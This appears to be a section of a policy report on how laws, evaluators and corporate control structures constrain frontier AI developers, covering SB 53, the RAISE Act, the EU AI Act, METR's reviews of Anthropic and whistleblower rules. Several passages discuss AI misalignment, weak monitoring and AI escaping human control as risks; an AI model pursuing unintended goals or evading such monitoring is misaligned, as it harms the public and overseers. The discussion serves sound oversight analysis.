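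A warning at the time of the offering also cannot cover everything a founder does later. People who bought Meta's shares in 2012 knew that Zuckerberg had most of the votes, but Meta had not told them that it would later propose issuing non-voting shares to help him keep control. And the argument that investors accepted the terms doesn't apply to people who are harmed by a model but never invested.

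## What governments and outside evaluators can reach

People who never invested in an AI company but are harmed by its model depend on what governments require of the company and what outsiders can find out about it.

Unequal votes make the people who run a company less accountable to its shareholders, but the company keeps the same legal duties and still answers to regulators, courts and the people it affects. Mark Zuckerberg can defeat any shareholder proposal at Meta because he has 60% of the votes, but Meta would have to report a dangerous incident to California however many votes he had.

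### Safety laws in California, New York and the European Union

Three laws place safety duties specifically on frontier developers:

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same large developers | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally above 10^25 operations, if they offer them in the EU |
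| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model | Much the same | Test models, reduce severe risks, secure the model, keep documents for the regulator |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
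| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework and must follow it. California can punish a company for violating its framework, but not for writing a weak one. The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticized Anthropic for creating a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

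Neither state can stop a release under these laws. An earlier version of New York's bill would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature dropped that ban in their final agreement. The European Commission has more power. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts and, as a last resort, restrict the model or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market.

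California's maximum fine equals about twelve minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its average rate for the first nine months of 2026. The European maximum is more serious, since 3% of the revenue from those nine months is about $1 billion. But a fine falls on all shareholders in proportion to their economic rights, and Anthropic's seven founders have only about 9.3% of these. Each founder would bear about $13 million of a $1 billion fine while holding shares worth about $29 billion. Unequal votes don't change a company's legal duties, but they can therefore make a fine less of a deterrent to the person who decides whether to comply. Neither a power to stop a release nor personal liability, which Britain already imposes on senior bankers, would have this weakness.

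Who controls a developer makes little difference under these laws. In SB 53, control matters only for measuring a developer's size, which includes the revenue of any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. If DeepSeek trained a large enough model, the revenue of High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, would count toward DeepSeek's. Google's revenue presumably wouldn't count toward Anthropic's, because Google's shares in Anthropic have no votes.

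New York goes a little further by requiring large developers to tell a new state office who their main owners are. The rule could miss the most important holders, depending on how the office applies it. For example, a list of the largest stakes would leave out Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose share has no economic rights. The EU's duties apply to whichever company provides the model, regardless of who elects its directors.

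### Federal moves against state law

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it, which Congress has not yet done.

One proposal to override state law was a draft federal bill that Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, shared with Congress. The draft leaked in the fall of 2026. Mowshowitz judged the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have replaced so much state law. Calvin objected that it also seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a company's systems. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

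The federal government has so far relied on voluntary safety commitments. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board scrutiny, and the White House was considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

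Unequal voting rights matter more to this accord than to the state laws because the accord relies partly on boards for scrutiny, and Zuckerberg can replace the members of Meta's board.

### The rules that bind DeepSeek

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, mostly concern what a public service may produce. Besides passing the security assessment before launch, DeepSeek must keep its service from generating illegal content, such as calls to overthrow the state. It must stop any such content it finds, correct the model and report to the authorities. Since September 2025 it has also had to label AI-generated material.

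These rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They apply less clearly to model weights that people download elsewhere, and they don't apply to a model that DeepSeek uses only internally. A government-backed framework from 2025 discusses the risk of losing control of AI, but it is voluntary. The 2023 rules address ownership only by requiring foreign investors to comply with China's foreign-investment laws. None of these duties depends on Liang's share of the votes.

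### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

Regulators depend heavily on what developers write about themselves. Outside evaluators can check some of it, but usually only as far as the developer lets them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside frontier developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. xAI and DeepSeek did not take part, and METR cannot make a company join.

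Access can be quite limited even when a developer agrees to give it. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) could use the model for ten business days. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final version.

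METR published its best-known review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on October 20, 2026. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In support of this claim, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic considers more likely.

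The reviewers worked only from the internal version of that report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason offers little reassurance about later models, which Anthropic is working to make more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

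Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. But the public version of the risk report left out examples that had led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had announced better terms five days earlier. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team gets access similar to an employee's. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR researchers received company laptops and office space, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish but can still redact some information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say whether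 it thinks a redaction was justified.

The first results under closer access appeared on November 5. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because AI that builds better AI could improve faster than people can check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and if so, publishing the evidence could have made the race more dangerous. But the public has to rely on METR's judgment without seeing it.

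Comparing the public and private versions of the August report shows some of what public readers miss. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate but sounded much more certain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

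An evaluator without legal power can still change what a company does. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to hold it in check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges points out that a bank can't send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

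Withdrawing METR's access would embarrass a company that wants people to think it is careful, which gives METR some protection there. METR has much less protection at a company whose controlling founder doesn't care about appearing careful. Shareholders who wanted an outside evaluator at xAI would have to persuade Elon Musk.

Legal access would not solve everything either. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Unlike a financial auditor, who can check accounts against agreed standards, an AI evaluator often has to decide what would count as good evidence. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can develop better standards, which Anthropic's redactions in November make harder.

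### Amodei's proposals and the charge of "regulatory capture"

Amodei wants Congress to make some of this oversight compulsory. He argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency laws were not enough. In September he called on developers to slow down and to let evaluators work inside their companies, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then outlined a federal law in November:

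- Developers would have to assess their models' risks.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside each frontier developer.
- A speed limit, perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days, would apply before a much stronger model could help build the next one.
- The government could block training that it considered too risky.

Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because people would lose the benefits of AI or have to wait for them. He says Anthropic has begun to follow the framework voluntarily.

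Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, usually to keep out competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related concern in September. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

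The charge has some merit. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones, and the leaked draft bill would have replaced state laws that Anthropic must obey. But a law with SB 53's revenue threshold would spare small developers, and the most expensive proposals would mainly affect frontier companies, including Anthropic.

Whether the speed limit helps Anthropic depends on which companies it covers. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and every developer must wait 90 days at the same stage. Anthropic waits first but regains its full lead once its rivals have waited too, so the rule protects the leader, as Sacks's charge would suggest. If the rule covers only American companies, DeepSeek could gain up to three months on them with each generation of models.

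A government power to block dangerous training could be useful even if Anthropic, its most prominent supporter, would profit from it. One advantage over any corporate structure is that it would apply equally to a cautious founder, a reckless one and an ordinary board.

### Sunset clauses could remove the wrong protections

None of Amodei's five principles is about who controls a developer. Other proposals would directly change who has control. The best-developed is the Council of Institutional Investors' call for stock exchanges to require sunset clauses for unequal voting rights. In 2018, Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, also called for exchange rules against making such rights permanent.

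The main objection is that a sunset clause gives power to shareholders, who may care less about safety than the founder did. The table shows what would happen if a law gave every share one vote today, with no exceptions:

| Controller | Power now | With one vote per share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 60.6% of votes | 13.4% |
| Elon Musk (SpaceX) | 82.4% of votes | About 42%, possibly more |
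| Anthropic's founders | About 55% of general votes | About 9% |
| Anthropic's trust | Four of seven directors | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints every director | About 23% of votes |
| Liang Wenfeng (DeepSeek) | 99.6% of votes | 99.6% |

A simple rule against special shares would end the special powers of Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit along with those of the founders. It would not affect Liang, whose partnerships hold ordinary shares. A better rule would exempt independent bodies that have no financial interest in the company or must serve a public mission. Lawmakers would have to define independence strictly, or a founder could keep the votes through a friendly trust. Exchange rules wouldn't apply to OpenAI while it remains private.

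### Publishing the agreements and giving notice of new controllers

Requiring companies to publish the agreements that determine control would be much easier. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, asked Anthropic in 2024 to publish its trust agreement. A regulator could require companies to publish such agreements as part of a safety framework, and the same rule could cover voting agreements and partnership contracts like DeepSeek's. Outsiders could then see, for instance, whether founders and employees can overrule Anthropic's trustees.

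Companies can object that such agreements contain private terms, or that publishing them would reveal weaknesses to a hostile buyer. They could redact personal and commercial details, as they already do in other contracts, but it would be hard to argue that the rules for removing a trustee are a trade secret. If a safeguard would fail against a hostile buyer once its terms were public, it is probably not a very good safeguard.

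Published agreements can go out of date, so regulators would also need to know when control changes. American bank law is a useful model because it generally requires anyone who wants to take control of a bank to notify the regulator 60 days ahead, and it lets the regulator refuse. The attorneys general who approved OpenAI's restructuring already obtained a form of advance notice, but only from that company.

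The usual objection to reviewing changes in control is that a developer short of money may need a buyer within weeks, and a long review could scare one off. A change in control is also hard to define. American merger law requires notice of many large purchases of voting shares but generally exempts purchases of non-voting ones. Control of Anthropic could change without any purchase if some of its founders left. A good rule would therefore depend on who can direct the votes rather than who has bought shares.

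### Public directors and a state veto

The legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed in 1975 that large American companies have directors who represent the public. At an AI company, a government or an independent commission could appoint one or two such directors, who would see internal test results and could object before a release. They couldn't block anything alone, but they would not depend on the founder for their seats.

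The United States tried something similar at Fannie Mae, a mortgage company with a public purpose, where for decades the president appointed five of the eighteen directors. Those directors had the same legal duties to the company as the others, and the Bush administration stopped filling the seats in 2004, four years before the government had to take the company over. Public directors of an AI company would need a different legal duty, such as the one that obliges OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety issues. Otherwise they might have to put shareholders first when shareholders' interests conflicted with the public's. They could also be political appointees who know little about AI.

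A golden share, a single share that carries a veto over certain decisions, would give the government more power however little of the company it owns. The Trump administration took one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when it allowed a Japanese company to buy the steelmaker. The veto covers decisions such as closing plants and moving the headquarters. Within months, the administration reportedly threatened to use it to keep an Illinois plant running, and the company changed its plans.

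The steel case shows that a golden share can work quickly and why it is dangerous. A government could use a veto over an AI company to protect jobs in an important state, punish a critic or demand a favor in return for approval. It might also want less caution than the founders do. If the government had held a veto over Anthropic's releases when the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, it could have threatened the company with much more than the loss of one contract.

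Lawmakers could reduce this danger by limiting the veto to specified safety risks, requiring written reasons and letting a court review them quickly. But a general law that let a regulator block dangerous training would provide much the same protection, cover every developer and give officials less opportunity to bargain with one company in private.

### Protecting employees who report danger

Regulators, trustees and outside directors have trouble learning what happens inside a developer, and employees often know first. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to share a report with an executive accused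 of wrongdoing in it.

A legally required reporting channel could matter a great deal at Anthropic, where the directors elected by the trust depend on staff whom the founders lead. If an engineer uses the channel to report that managers hid a bad test result, the law requires that the report reach those directors, even if the founders don't want it to, and the directors can then order a delay. At Meta, the same report would reach a board that Zuckerberg can replace, so an employee might do better to go to the authorities.

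SB 53's whistleblower protection is fairly narrow because it leaves out many employees and contractors who may notice a danger by chance. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in 2025 that would protect a wider group. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026.

The main objection to broader whistleblower protection is that it could expose trade secrets or details that help attackers. That risk justifies sending sensitive reports to a regulator that can keep them confidential, but it doesn't justify letting a company punish the person who made the report. Employees also need to trust that the protection will work, because a lawsuit over a dismissal can take years and a court can't easily restore a career in a small industry.
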